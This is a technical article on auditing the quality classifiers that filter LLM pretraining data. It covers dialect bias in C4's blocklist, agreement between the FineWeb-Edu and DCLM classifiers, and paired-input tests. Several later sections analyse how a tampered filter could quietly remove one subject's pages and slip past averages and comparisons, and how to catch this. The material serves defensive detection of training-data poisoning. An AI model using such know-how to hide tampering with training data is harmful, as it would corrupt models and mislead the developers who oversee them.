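The developers of the C4 dataset removed every page that contained a word from a blocklist meant to catch offensive language. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues made a version without that step and found that the blocklist had removed 30 million of 395 million pages. They sorted a random 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the sampled pages, were mostly sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics.

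The team then used a language model trained on tweets to estimate the dialect of each page. The blocklist had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

The paper's figures imply that African American English made up only about 0.6% of the removed pages, and White-aligned English almost 80%. Someone reading those pages would have had no reason to suspect that pages in African American English were removed at nearly seven times the rate of pages in White-aligned English.

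### Matching on length and source

A filter may remove pages on one subject at a higher rate because they are longer, not because of the subject itself. The pages that C4's blocklist removed averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those it kept, probably because a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word. Any group that tends to write long pages would therefore lose a larger share of them.

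Dodge and colleagues don't describe matching pages by length in their comparison of dialects, but length alone is unlikely to explain the gap they found. If every word were equally likely to be on the blocklist, pages in African American English would have to be about 8.5 times as long as those in White-aligned English to produce that gap.

To allow for length, a developer can divide pages into length bands and compare removal rates within each. In this invented example, a filter removes 90% of the whole pool, and 11 of 200 pages on a subject survive instead of the expected 20:

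| Page length | Removal rate for other pages | Pages on the subject | Expected survivors | Actual survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 98% | 160 | 3.2 | 3 |
| Long | 80% | 40 | 8 | 8 |

The filter removes more pages on this subject only because most of them are short. Among pages of the same length, it removes those on this subject at the same rate as those on other subjects.

A pair's source matters for the same reason. *Who's in and who's out?* audits the filtering of image-caption pairs from DataComp, a benchmark for choosing image training data. The filter used CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption fits an image, and kept the top 30% of pairs. Pairs from websites in Western countries passed more often than those from elsewhere. About 48% of pairs with English captions passed, which implies that about 20% of pairs in all other languages combined did. The gap between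 countries was smaller when the researchers compared only English captions, so language explained part of it. They warn that the remaining gaps don't prove that CLIP responded to the group itself, since some groups' images may come from websites with better captions.

Pages from the same website also tend to pass or fail together. If the 200 pages in the earlier example came from only four websites, the odds of 1 in 5 million would not apply, because one badly formatted site could account for 50 removals. Counting websites instead of pages gives a more realistic estimate of the uncertainty.

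Matching can also hide real problems. If someone altered a filter to reject one website, comparing pages only with others from the same site would make the removals look normal. Developers should examine both the raw and matched comparisons and find out which feature accounts for any difference between them.

### Testing many subjects

As with training runs on many topics, comparing removal rates on many subjects produces some false alarms. For two groups with pass rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is approximately:

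(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) ÷ *n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ÷ *n*₂)

In one DataComp comparison, the filter passed 847 of 3,070 images that software associated with men (27.6%) and 608 of 2,444 that it associated with women (24.9%). The difference was 2.7 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 5.0. If the filter treated both groups alike, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 2.3% of the time.

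The Bonferroni correction, the simplest correction for multiple tests, divides the usual 5% cut-off by the number of tests. With three tests, each result would need a probability below 1.7%, so this one would no longer count as significant. The study compared far more than three groups. A second method of estimating gender found a 3.8-point gap, but it used the same sample of images, so it isn't independent confirmation.

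The correction matters much less when a filter removes nearly everything on a subject. The table assumes that the filter normally removes 90% of pages, and shows how many pages on a subject it would have to remove, keeping none, for the result to be significant.

| Subjects tested | Pages needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29 |
| 24 | 59 |
| 1,000 | 94 |
| 100,000 | 138 |

Testing 100,000 subjects instead of one requires fewer than five times as many pages per subject. The earlier example, in which two of 200 pages survived, would remain significant even if the developer tested 250,000 subjects, so it makes sense to test a very long list. Most of the work is assigning pages to subjects, which a computer can do.

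The correction only guards against differences that arise by chance. An educational filter might correctly remove 99% of casino advertisements, and that higher removal rate would be statistically significant. A long list could produce thousands of real differences with innocent explanations, so people would have to read samples of the pages to judge which differences conflict with the filter's purpose.

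### Subjects that nobody thought to check

Grouping documents by content can reveal subjects that a developer wouldn't have listed. To see how FineWeb-Edu's filter changed the mix of topics, Penedo and colleagues took 50,000 documents from before filtering and 50,000 from after. They used an embedding model to place similar documents close together, found the 100 densest clusters and had a language model name them. They then compared each cluster's share of the two datasets.

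Shares can be converted into rough survival rates:

survival rate for a topic = overall survival rate × (share after ÷ share before)

FineWeb-Edu kept about 8.7% of FineWeb's tokens. If a topic's share fell by half, only about 4.3% of its text survived.

This method works for broad topics such as entertainment or travel. A subject that makes up 1 in 100,000 documents has only about a 39% chance of appearing in a sample of 50,000, and it won't form a cluster of its own.

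Even checking every document can miss systematic removal if the topics are too broad. Suppose the 200 affected pages belong to a topic with 100,000 pages. Removing 198 of them instead of 180 raises the topic's removal rate from 90% to 90.018%. Chance alone could easily move that rate by 0.1 percentage points, so the change would be too small to detect.

Another approach is to look for topics that have disappeared completely. *Is there something I'm missing?* (Roitblat, 2020) tested how often ordinary classification errors cause this. Roitblat used software to sort 1,676 short social media posts into 100 topics, then trained a classifier to find the same posts among others. The classifier missed 19% of them, but all 100 topics still appeared among those it found. The result was the same with a second type of classifier.

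An empty topic would therefore be a strong warning sign for a filter that loses only a fifth of the relevant documents. It means much less for a filter that removes 90% of all documents, which has a 35% chance of emptying a ten-page topic by luck. A check for empty topics would also miss a topic with one surviving document, even if the filter had removed nearly all of it.

A high recall (the share of target documents that a search finds) can give false reassurance for the same reason. The model-assisted rule in Xin's audit caught 98.2% of the benchmark copies in datasets that Xin had set aside for testing. But Xin could count only copies that at least one of three search methods had flagged as possible matches. If those searches found only half of all copies, the rule's true recall would be about 49%. Nobody reviewed the pairs that the searches didn't flag, so the audit can't show what the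 true recall is.

A list of subjects has the same weakness. A keyword search for bicycle repair won't find a guide that uses unusual terms. A filter might also remove pages that make a particular argument but keep others on the same subject that use similar words. The overall rate for the subject could then look normal. The comparison also has to start from the original crawl, or it will miss pages that an earlier step removed.

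Choosing subjects at random helps only if the problem is common. If a filter mishandles 1% of the subjects on a list, testing about 300 gives a 95% chance of including at least one mishandled subject. If it mishandles only one subject out of 100,000, the developer would have to test 95,000 for the same chance, and the list would still have to include that subject.

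## What does it mean when quality classifiers disagree?

Counting the documents that pass a filter works only for subjects on the developer's list. Without a list, the developer can run a second classifier over the same documents and review any page that only one of the two would keep. But the best-known quality classifiers disagree about most of the pages they select, so a disagreement is weak evidence that either is faulty.

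### Measuring agreement

Rank correlation needs no threshold, but it covers all the documents, so it depends largely on pages that neither filter would keep. The Jaccard index covers only the kept pages:

Jaccard index = pages that both filters keep ÷ pages that at least one keeps

Kappa, the measure used earlier for human reviewers, counts agreement on discarded pages too and corrects for chance. The Jaccard index has no such correction, so the developer has to work out the chance level separately. If two unrelated filters each keep a share *k*, both keep *k*² of the pages and at least one keeps 2*k* − *k*², so:

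chance Jaccard index = *k* ÷ (2 − *k*)

| Share each filter keeps | Chance Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 5.3% |
| 30% | 17.6% |
| 50% | 33.3% |
| 80% | 66.7% |

A 30% overlap between two filters is far above chance if each keeps a tenth of the pool, but below chance if each keeps half.

Two classifiers can have a high rank correlation and still keep very different data. The classifiers that Ali and colleagues compared had rank correlations above 0.87. If scores follow a bell curve, two filters with a rank correlation of 0.87 that each keep 10% of the data would share only about two thirds of their selections, a Jaccard index of about 49%.

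### Two classifiers on one crawl

Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Nemotron-CC*, describe how Nvidia built a large English dataset. They ran the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers on one Common Crawl snapshot from 2021 and counted the documents that each rated as high quality:

| Selected by | Documents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both classifiers | 1,152,821 | 10.1% |
| FineWeb-Edu only | 4,022,294 | 35.4% |
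| DCLM only | 6,184,540 | 54.4% |
| At least one | 11,359,655 | 100% |

The Jaccard index is 10.1%. DCLM's classifier selected only 22% of FineWeb-Edu's choices, and FineWeb-Edu's selected only 16% of DCLM's.

Across 13 snapshots, including this one, FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated 8% of the text as high quality and DCLM's rated 11%. If the same shares apply to the documents in this snapshot, two unrelated filters would have a Jaccard index of about 4.9%, so both classifiers rated roughly twice as many pages as high quality as chance would produce. They would agree on about 85% of all pages, but nearly all of those would be pages that both rejected, and kappa would be only about 0.10.

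Su and colleagues also listed the 1,000 web domains that supplied the most pages to each selection. Only 368 domains were on both lists. FineWeb-Edu's classifier selected many pages from dictionaries and encyclopaedias. DCLM's classifier selected 36,521 pages from the blogging site LiveJournal. It also selected over three times as many pages as FineWeb-Edu's did from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites.

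### Agreement can come from a shared method

*Meta-rater* (Zhuang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports rank correlations among 25 scores on 200,000 documents from SlimPajama, an open training dataset. Scores produced by models, such as educational value and depth of reasoning, mostly had correlations below 0.6 with the other scores. Word count, sentence count and similar statistics had correlations above 0.85, probably because they all depend on length.

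Three scores measured how closely a document resembled one kind of text each: books, Wikipedia and mathematical writing. Although these are very different kinds of writing, the correlations between the scores were above 0.95. All three scores compared short sequences of words, and this shared method apparently affected the results more than the choice of reference text did.

Even so, the scores were not interchangeable. Zhuang's team trained one 1.3-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens selected using the book score, and another on 30 billion selected using the Wikipedia score. Each selection was about 5% of the dataset. The model trained on book-like text scored 46.9 on commonsense reasoning, compared with 41.9 for the model trained on Wikipedia-like text. The Wikipedia model did better on general knowledge, 54.9 to 52.5. Chance may explain part of these gaps, but two scores can rank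 a whole dataset similarly and still put different documents at the top.

Scores with the same stated aim can disagree too. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) reports correlations between 0.04 and 0.33 when comparing six measures of educational value with the FineWeb-Edu score. Together, the six measures explained only 23% of the variation in that score. These figures exaggerate the disagreement because the pages had already passed FineWeb-Edu's filter, which narrows the range of scores and so lowers the correlations.

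### Different classifiers find different useful text

Low agreement may simply mean that "quality" has no single definition. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* points out that a perfect classifier of DCLM's type would rank each document by this ratio:

how likely the document is among the wanted examples ÷ how likely it is among the unwanted ones

Two classifiers trained on different examples estimate different ratios, so they should disagree even if neither makes a mistake. For example, a bicycle repair guide may closely resemble one classifier's wanted examples but not the other's.

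While building a small language model at Hugging Face, Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (*SmolLM2*, 2025) compared the two classifiers' datasets. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, DCLM or mixtures of the two.

| Benchmark | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM | 60% FineWeb-Edu, 40% DCLM | 40% FineWeb-Edu, 60% DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 37.5 | 35.5 | 37.0 | 36.5 |
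| ARC | 57.5 | 53.5 | 56.0 | 53.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 41.9 | 40.8 | 41.9 | 39.0 |
| HellaSwag | 60.1 | 62.3 | 62.2 | 61.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 36.2 | 40.1 | 38.5 | 39.9 |
| PIQA | 76.2 | 76.9 | 76.4 | 75.7 |
| Average | 51.6 | 51.5 | 52.0 | 51.0 |

FineWeb-Edu did better on school-like tests, while DCLM did better on tests about everyday situations, but their average scores were almost equal. The team chose a 60/40 mix of the two, which on most tests scored close to whichever dataset did better. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* describes a later model that was also trained on both datasets.

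The mix leads only slightly on average, and reversing the proportions put it behind, so these results don't show that mixing does more than balance the two datasets' strengths. The datasets also differ in how their developers extracted and deduplicated the text.

In *QuaDMix*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared the classifiers more cleanly by applying them to the same pool. They tuned the weight of each classifier's score with thousands of tiny training runs, then trained 530-million-parameter models on the top 5% of documents. The models' average score was 37.4 with FineWeb-Edu's classifier alone, 37.3 with DCLM's alone and 38.7 with both. Adding a third filter raised it only to 39.0.

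This gain may arise because each classifier recognises useful text that the other misses, or because averaging two inaccurate measurements of the same quality improves the selection. The SmolLM2 results favour the first explanation, because random errors wouldn't make one dataset better for teaching school subjects and the other better for teaching everyday reasoning.

Combining scores without tuning can make the selection worse. When Liu and colleagues merged the selections of all three filters, the average fell to 36.0. The merged set was more than twice as large, so it also included weaker documents. In Zhuang's experiments, an equal-weight average of all 25 scores gave 44.7, compared with 45.8 for FineWeb-Edu's classifier alone and 47.0 for learned weights.

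Su's team had more success by ranking documents into 20 equal groups with each of three classifiers and giving each document the highest of its three ranks. One classifier was DCLM's, and the other two followed FineWeb-Edu's recipe with labels from Mistral's and Nvidia's models. The combination rated 25% of the text as high quality, compared with 9–14% for each classifier alone. Models with 8 billion parameters averaged 59.4 when trained on the combined selection and 58.0–58.4 when trained on a single classifier's selection.

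The lead over DCLM depends on one test of social reasoning, where the DCLM model scored 33.9, about what guessing among three options would give. Without that test, DCLM would lead by 61.5 to 61.1. The smaller selections also had to be repeated more during training. The experiment therefore shows that combining classifiers can find much more text of similar value, but not that this text is better.

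### How well do the scores measure quality?

Some of the disagreement is probably error. The *Beam Model Technical Report* tests both public classifiers on a small set of web pages that Reflection's researchers selected to expose mistakes, such as well-written pages on taboo subjects. DCLM's classifier had a ROC-AUC of 65% and FineWeb-Edu's had 52%, barely better than guessing. The team also compared the classifiers' scores with a strong language model's ranking of about 100 other documents. The rank correlation was 0.02 for DCLM's classifier and 0.37 for FineWeb-Edu's.

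Reflection's own classifier reached 91% and 0.88. It had learned from a language model's labels, so it may share some of the ranking model's preferences. But in training runs on general web text, its selections also gave 1.35 times the compute efficiency of DCLM's. Such a large improvement would be harder to explain if the classifiers differed only in their preferences.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* proposes a stricter test of whether a score measures quality. Clean text is easier to learn from, so a model trained on it should predict messy text at least as well as a model trained on the messy text itself. This mostly held when the researchers made text messier by shuffling words, but not when they graded text by a classifier's score. They concluded that the score was closer to a measure of style or subject than of quality. Filtering with the classifier still raised benchmark scores,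 so a filter can fail this test and be useful.

When Su and colleagues tested their 20 groups late in training, the top group was clearly the best, but the next seven hardly differed from one another. If classifiers disagree only about which of those seven groups a document belongs in, the disagreement may have little effect on the trained model.

The evidence suggests that the two public classifiers select different kinds of useful text, but each also makes many mistakes. To find out which explains more of the disagreement between a particular pair, a developer can train one model on pages that only the first classifier keeps, another on pages that only the second keeps, and a third on a random sample. If the first two models both beat the third, each classifier finds useful text that the other misses. If one of them doesn't, the pages that only its classifier keeps are probably mistakes.

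Disagreements also show which pages are worth labelling. Reflection repeatedly improved its mathematics, code and science classifiers using examples where they disagreed with a stronger model.

### Using agreement as an alarm

A developer with several classifiers can look for one that disagrees with all the others. *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels* (Jung and Lease, 2012) studied ten classifiers that different teams had built to judge whether documents were relevant to a search. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.27 for all ten. Leaving out one classifier raised it to 0.50.

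One of the ten classifiers had a Jaccard index of 2–13% with the others, while the other nine overlapped with each other by 45–75%. On 1,000 expert-labeled documents, half of them relevant, it was 37% accurate, compared with 53–70% for the rest. Reversing all its answers would have raised its accuracy to 63%, higher than that of three other classifiers.

The low agreement was a correct sign of a broken classifier, but it couldn't have shown whether the outlier was much worse or much better than the others. Jung and Lease note that earlier studies had trouble recognising the best systems because no other system made the same unusual choices.

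Classifiers that agreed closely were not necessarily accurate either. The three that overlapped most, by 69–75%, were the least accurate apart from the outlier. They each marked about 80% of the expert-labelled documents as relevant, and at that rate even unrelated classifiers would overlap by about two thirds. The most accurate classifier overlapped with the other eight by only 45–52%.

### When classifiers share a teacher

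Comparing two classifiers won't reveal mistakes that both learned from the same annotator, including any caused by tampering. Classifiers with different annotators can also share a bias. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) tests FineWeb-Edu's classifier and the two that Su's team built by the same recipe. Each learned from a different language model's labels for the same 460,000 pages. On 100,000 documents, the three classifiers' average scores were between 1.17 and 1.19. Rephrasing the documents in the style of Wikipedia raised all three averages, to between 1.49 and 1.60. A developer who compared only the original averages would have missed this shared preference for a style.

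### Why a small change is hard to see

Suppose someone alters FineWeb-Edu's classifier to reject 10,000 pages on one subject that it would otherwise have kept in the 2021 snapshot. If DCLM's classifier keeps the usual 22% of them, about 2,200 pages join the 6.18 million that only DCLM's classifier keeps. Both classifiers reject the other 7,800, so those pages don't appear as disagreements.

The Jaccard index would fall from 10.15% to 10.14%. Someone would need to read about 8,300 randomly sampled pages that only DCLM selects to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one affected page, and any such page would look like an ordinary difference between the classifiers.

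The rule for combining classifiers also affects what someone could do by tampering with one of them. If a page is kept whenever any classifier rates it highly, the tamperer can add unwanted pages but can't remove pages that the other classifiers rate highly. If a page must pass every classifier, the tamperer can remove any page.

### Comparing a classifier with its own copy

A developer can reduce normal disagreement by comparing the classifier with an earlier version or one retrained independently. Suppose a clean copy, retrained with a new random seed, differs from the original on about 1% of the 5.18 million pages it keeps, or 52,000 pages. The 1% is invented, and a developer would measure the real rate by retraining several times. If the altered classifier rejects another 10,000 pages on one subject, those pages make up about 16% of the pages that only the clean copy keeps. A developer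 who read 17 of that larger group at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one page on the affected subject.

Sorting the changed pages by score makes the comparison more sensitive. Retraining should mostly change decisions on pages near the threshold, so a group of pages that drops from well above it to below it is worth investigating, just as Turki and colleagues examined large changes in rank. A careful tamperer could keep the score changes small, so the developer should also count changed decisions by subject and website.

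The comparison can reveal tampering only if the copy doesn't contain it too:

| Comparison | Normal disagreement | Tampering it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted earlier version, same settings | Almost none if nothing should have changed | Changes made before that version |
| Copy retrained on the same labels | Small | Altered labels |
| Copy trained on new labels from the same annotator | Larger | An altered annotator or prompt |
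| Copy trained on a different annotator's labels | Possibly a third of kept pages | Small changes hidden by normal disagreement |

Each replacement removes one possible source of tampering but adds new disagreement, so the developer should start with the closest trusted copy and replace one part at a time. For example, if a group of pages returns only after the developer replaces the labels, the developer should inspect the original labels.

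## How can paired inputs show what a classifier responds to?

Comparing two classifiers shows which pages they treat differently, but not which feature of those pages caused the difference. A paired-input test can identify the feature because it uses two versions of a page that differ only in that feature. For example, a developer could add headings to the bicycle hub guide without changing any of its instructions.

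Comparing groups of real pages can't isolate a cause the way paired inputs can. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web texts that software had labelled as African American Language or White Mainstream English. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the African American texts, but these texts were also about a third shorter on average. When native speakers read C4 texts that the software had labelled as African American Language with at least 90% confidence, they found features of the dialect in only 23%. Some of the texts were just lists of search terms and artists' names. The filters may have responded partly to length or to keyword lists. A paired test would instead give the filters the same passage in both dialects.

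### Changes that should and shouldn't matter

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted this kind of testing from software engineering in a tool called CheckList. An invariance test changes the input in a way that shouldn't affect the result, and fails if the result changes. A directional test makes a change with a known effect, and fails if the score moves the wrong way. Both tests only compare two outputs of the same model, so a developer can run them on any sample of pages without labelling it first.

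One study tested commercial models that judge whether a text is positive or negative. Replacing one place name with another changed the verdict of Google's model in 20.8% of cases. Adding insults such as "You are lame" to messages about airlines made the model's score more positive by over 0.1 in 34.6% of cases.

An invariance test for a quality classifier keeps a text's meaning and changes its length, formatting, dialect, named group, political subject or source. A directional test can keep the style and make the facts false, for example by telling readers to pack a bicycle hub with flour instead of grease. Mohri and colleagues found that large models can learn from messy text, but they say false text that looks just like good text could still do harm. They didn't find much of it in Common Crawl.

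The best-known quality classifiers would probably fail a test of this kind. The prompt used for FineWeb-Edu has no instruction to check whether a page is correct. DCLM's classifier uses only words and pairs of words, so swapping "left" and "right" in an instruction barely changes its input. Nobody seems to have published such a test of either classifier. A developer who wants accurate training data would need to check accuracy separately.

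### The flip rate

A change in score affects the training data only if it moves a page across the threshold. The flip rate measures how often this happens:

flip rate = pairs with one version kept and the other discarded ÷ all pairs

In this invented example, a classifier scores 10,000 pages and keeps those with at least 2.5 points. Adding headings raises every score by 0.1.

| Score without headings | Pages | Decision without headings | Decision with headings |
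|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2.4 | 8,800 | Discard | Discard |
| From 2.4 to just under 2.5 | 200 | Discard | Keep |
| 2.5 or more | 1,000 | Keep | Keep |

The flip rate is only 2%, but the filter now keeps 20% more pages. A score shift of 0.1 would look negligible on a single page. A page's score could rise from 0.5 to 1.5 without changing the decision, but the rise is still worth recording because the developer may later lower the threshold or use the scores to decide how often to repeat each page.

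Developers should count flips in each direction separately, because a change that adds 200 pages and removes 200 others may leave the average score the same. They should also compare flip rates only between tests that make the same number of edits per page. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) defines the rate differently, as the share of originals for which at least one altered version gets a different label. If each edit had an independent 2% chance of causing a flip, ten edits per page would give a rate of 18% by that definition.

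### Lessons from toxicity classifiers

Researchers developed many of these methods on classifiers that detect abusive comments. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, describe a model that gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. Words such as "gay" had appeared often in the toxic training examples, so the model treated the word itself as a sign of toxicity. To measure the problem, the team swapped identity terms in comments and calculated the average gap:

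gap = average of |score of original − score of altered version|

Swapping one identity term for another can change the score a comment should get. Garg and colleagues point out that "That's so gay" is more likely to be an insult than "That's so straight". They therefore focused on comments that people had rated as non-toxic, where a swap is less likely to change the correct score.

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains 29 tests with 3,728 short texts. Each harmless text differs as little as possible from a hateful one, as with "I love immigrants" and "I hate immigrants". Five people labelled every text, and the team dropped any text for which fewer than four agreed with the intended label.

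Perspective correctly identified 89.5% of the hateful texts, but only 3.8% of harmless sentences such as "No Muslim deserves to die". SiftNinja, another commercial tool, got 96.2% of those sentences right, but only because it rated almost everything as harmless. It found just 9% of the hateful texts. Its accuracy was similar, at 23–28%, for all seven groups the tests covered. A quality classifier that gave every page the same score would likewise pass every invariance test, so a test suite needs directional tests too.

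The tests also revealed bias that an overall score would hide. One research model correctly classified 35% of the texts about women but 69–74% of the same sentences about each of the other groups. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the method to ten languages. It omits tests of reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalent, so translating an English suite isn't always enough.

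### Few tests of pretraining filters

Researchers have published few paired-input tests of the quality classifiers that select pretraining data. The closest is in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, which used Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia. The rewriting raised average scores and moved about 6% of pages above FineWeb-Edu's threshold (the abstract gives 7%). For comparison, the filter normally keeps about 8.7% of FineWeb's tokens. The paper doesn't report how many pages fell below the threshold.

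The score for a customer's review of a cup of tea rose from 0.52 to 2.76, which rounds to 3, enough to pass. The score for a post inviting readers to reply with a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79. The score for a lesson on binary code hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.15.

Part of the problem may come from the annotator. When students scored 100 pages using FineWeb-Edu's prompt, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than a Llama model's. The researchers had picked pages whose classifier scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

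A related method adds known texts to a large set of web pages and checks how highly the classifier ranks them. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a family of French and English models, reports that DCLM's classifier placed every question from MMLU and from GSM8k, a set of school maths problems, in the top 5%. If a developer kept only that 5%, any benchmark questions leaked onto the web would become about 20 times as common in the training data. The filter could then raise benchmark scores in an ablation run without making the model more capable.

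Tests of language models in other judging tasks give mixed results. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), models that reviewed research papers gave higher scores after another model polished the wording without changing the content. But *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found no strong preference for rewritten text when Google's Gemini judged whether documents were relevant to a search. A reviewer is probably more likely than a relevance judge to consider style, so developers need to test an annotator on its own task.

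*Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) tests how the named author affects a text's score by changing only that name. Claude scored one text 0.77 points higher when it was labeled as a rival model's work, while Gemini scored another 0.28 points lower when it was labeled as a rival's. Because the effect depends on the text, a few examples could easily give the wrong impression.

### When length stands in for quality

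In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, the classifier that confused length with quality was trained on OpenOrca, a collection of 3 million instructions and answers. These are shorter than typical web pages, so the classifier learned to give short pages high scores.

Changing the examples of wanted text didn't fix the length bias, but matching the length of the unwanted examples did, because the classifier could no longer use length to tell the two sets apart. (The paper's main text describes setting a minimum length for the wanted texts, while a figure caption describes removing long ones.) A classifier trained on a different set of wanted text, KnowledgePile, didn't have the bias.

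The team found the problem by comparing the lengths of the pages each classifier selected. A paired test could confirm the cause by scoring a page and a shortened version that keeps its main points. The embedding model behind FineWeb-Edu's classifier takes at most 512 tokens, so a change beyond that limit would not affect the page's score.

### Removing bad text instead of finding good text

In the same study, strict filtering often made models worse at predicting the wanted examples while raising their benchmark scores. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, the strictest filters produced models that were worse at this than a model trained on unfiltered web text. These results challenge a common explanation of why quality classifiers work, which is that they find web pages similar to the wanted examples. If this were true, stricter filtering should make models better at predicting those examples.

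This can happen because a page can score highly mainly by being unlike ordinary web text. To check this, the team divided KnowledgePile into ten groups by classifier score. As filtering became stricter, the models got steadily better at predicting the top group and much worse at predicting the bottom one. In effect, the classifier was filtering its own reference set, and the texts it scored highly were closer to the benchmark questions.

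The team also tried CRISP, a method that selects web pages to match the wanted examples as closely as possible. When the wanted examples came from OpenOrca, models trained on CRISP's selection predicted OpenOrca better but scored lower on benchmarks than models trained on the classifier's selection.

In another experiment, the team used a classifier to select the top 20% of web text as a new reference set. A model trained on this set reached 50.1% benchmark accuracy. The team then trained a new classifier to recognise similar text and kept only the top 1% of pages, which raised accuracy to 53.8%. Some of this gain may come from stricter filtering.

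The researchers conclude that quality filtering helps mainly by removing bad text, not by finding a small amount of excellent text. Their evidence comes mostly from models with 350 million parameters and from one easy benchmark. In one exception, where they used ARC questions as the wanted examples, stricter filtering improved both the benchmark scores and the prediction of those examples.

A developer can also test how much of a page's score depends on clutter by removing advertisements and menu text and leaving the rest unchanged.

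### A compact test suite

A suite for a quality classifier could have nine sets of 400 pairs each. In each set, 300 of the original pages would come from a random sample of the pool. The other 100 would be pages that score close to the threshold, half just above it and half just below.

| Feature | Change | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Shorten the page but keep its main points | Same |
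| Formatting | Add headings and lists | Same |
| Dialect | Have a native speaker rewrite the page | Same |
| Named group | Replace one nationality or religion with another | Same |
| Political subject | Replace one party with another in a neutral explanation | Same |
| Source | Change the author or website name | Same |
| Clutter | Remove advertisements and menus | Same or higher |
| Order | Shuffle the sentences | Lower |
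| Facts | Make key facts false | Lower, if the filter should judge accuracy |

Scoring these 7,200 texts would take about ten seconds of GPU time if each had 1,000 tokens and scoring ran as fast as it did when Penedo's team scored FineWeb. Checking the pairs would take about 60 hours at one minute per pair.

The developer should set the pass criteria before seeing results. A reasonable starting point for the first six features is to allow at most one flip among the 300 random pairs. With one flip, the developer can be 95% confident that the true flip rate is below about 1.6%.

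Pages close to the threshold will flip more often, but a harmless change should move about as many up as down. If 30 of the 100 pairs flip, a split of 20 to 10 could easily be chance, while a split of 21 to 9 or worse would happen by chance less than 5% of the time. A classifier that favors none of the six features still has about a one in four chance of failing at least one test, so the developer should repeat any failed test with new pairs. For shuffled sentences and false facts, the developer could require the score to fall in at least 90% of pairs.

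The same pairs can test the annotator. A language model may score the same text differently from one run to the next, so the developer should score each original several times and measure how often its score flips. If the annotator and the classifier both respond to formatting, the fault is probably in the annotator or its prompt. If only the classifier does, the developer should look at how it was trained.

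The developer should rerun the suite whenever the model, prompt, labels or code changes, and compare the new scores with those stored from the previous version. If only the threshold changes, recounting the flips is enough. Keeping some pairs secret and replacing others over time makes it harder for anyone to tune a classifier to pass the suite.

### When a pair differs in more than one way

Language models can write pairs with little human effort, but they often change more than the developer asked for. In the Wikipedia experiment, Qwen ended its version of the binary code lesson with a sentence recommending the lesson to educators, despite instructions not to add anything new. That sentence could itself affect an educational score. *Generate Your Counterfactuals* (Madaan, Padhi and colleagues, 2021) used a model to change the place in "My friend lives in beautiful London". One result was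 "My friend lives in majestic downtown Chicago", which changes the description as well as the city.

*Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues, 2022) compared several methods of removing references to Islam from harmless comments and checked the results by hand. About 62% of a language model's rewrites were good enough to use, compared with 84.5% of those made by word substitution. But substitution only replaced references to Islam with references to Christianity, and it lowered Perspective's toxicity scores by an average of 0.08. The model's more varied rewrites lowered them by 0.15, so the size of the measured bias depended on what replaced the original reference.

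Mechanical edits avoid some of these problems. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) reports that putting text in capital letters cut one topic classifier's accuracy from 93% to 77% but didn't affect a simple word-based classifier. For features such as style, which a program can't change as cleanly, a developer can have a model rewrite each page twice, once in its original style and once in the new one. Comparing the two rewrites removes much of the effect of rewriting itself.

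A classifier that passes every paired test may still remove one group's pages more often than another's, perhaps because the first group writes more on forums with short posts. Developers therefore also need to compare removal rates on real pages.

A suite also finds only the dependencies that its designers thought to test. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result on one of their tests shows only that a model lacks one particular weakness. A classifier altered to reject pages that mention a certain small town would probably pass all nine sets, because none of the 3,600 pairs is likely to mention that town.

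## Why can tampering with a filter leave average benchmark scores unchanged?

A classifier altered to reject pages about one small town would probably pass both an ablation run and a paired-input test. Aggregate scores cover so many subjects that losing one hardly changes them. They are just as unlikely to reveal a filter that lets a few hundred harmful documents through.

### How an average hides a loss

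Suppose a benchmark has 14,000 questions, about as many as MMLU, and 40 of them concern one subject. Someone tampers with the filter so that it removes most pages on that subject, and a model trained on the remaining data gets 40% of those questions right instead of 70%. The effect on the overall score is:

change in average = share of questions on the subject × change in accuracy on them

That comes to 40 ÷ 14,000 × 30 points, or less than 0.09 points. The model has lost 12 right answers out of 14,000.

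At an overall accuracy of 60%, the score has a standard error of about 0.4 points, because a different set of 14,000 questions would give a slightly different score. Some of this error cancels out when both models answer the same questions, but noise from training doesn't. Magnusson's team found that scores on individual benchmarks varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 points, which is over 20 times the change in this example.

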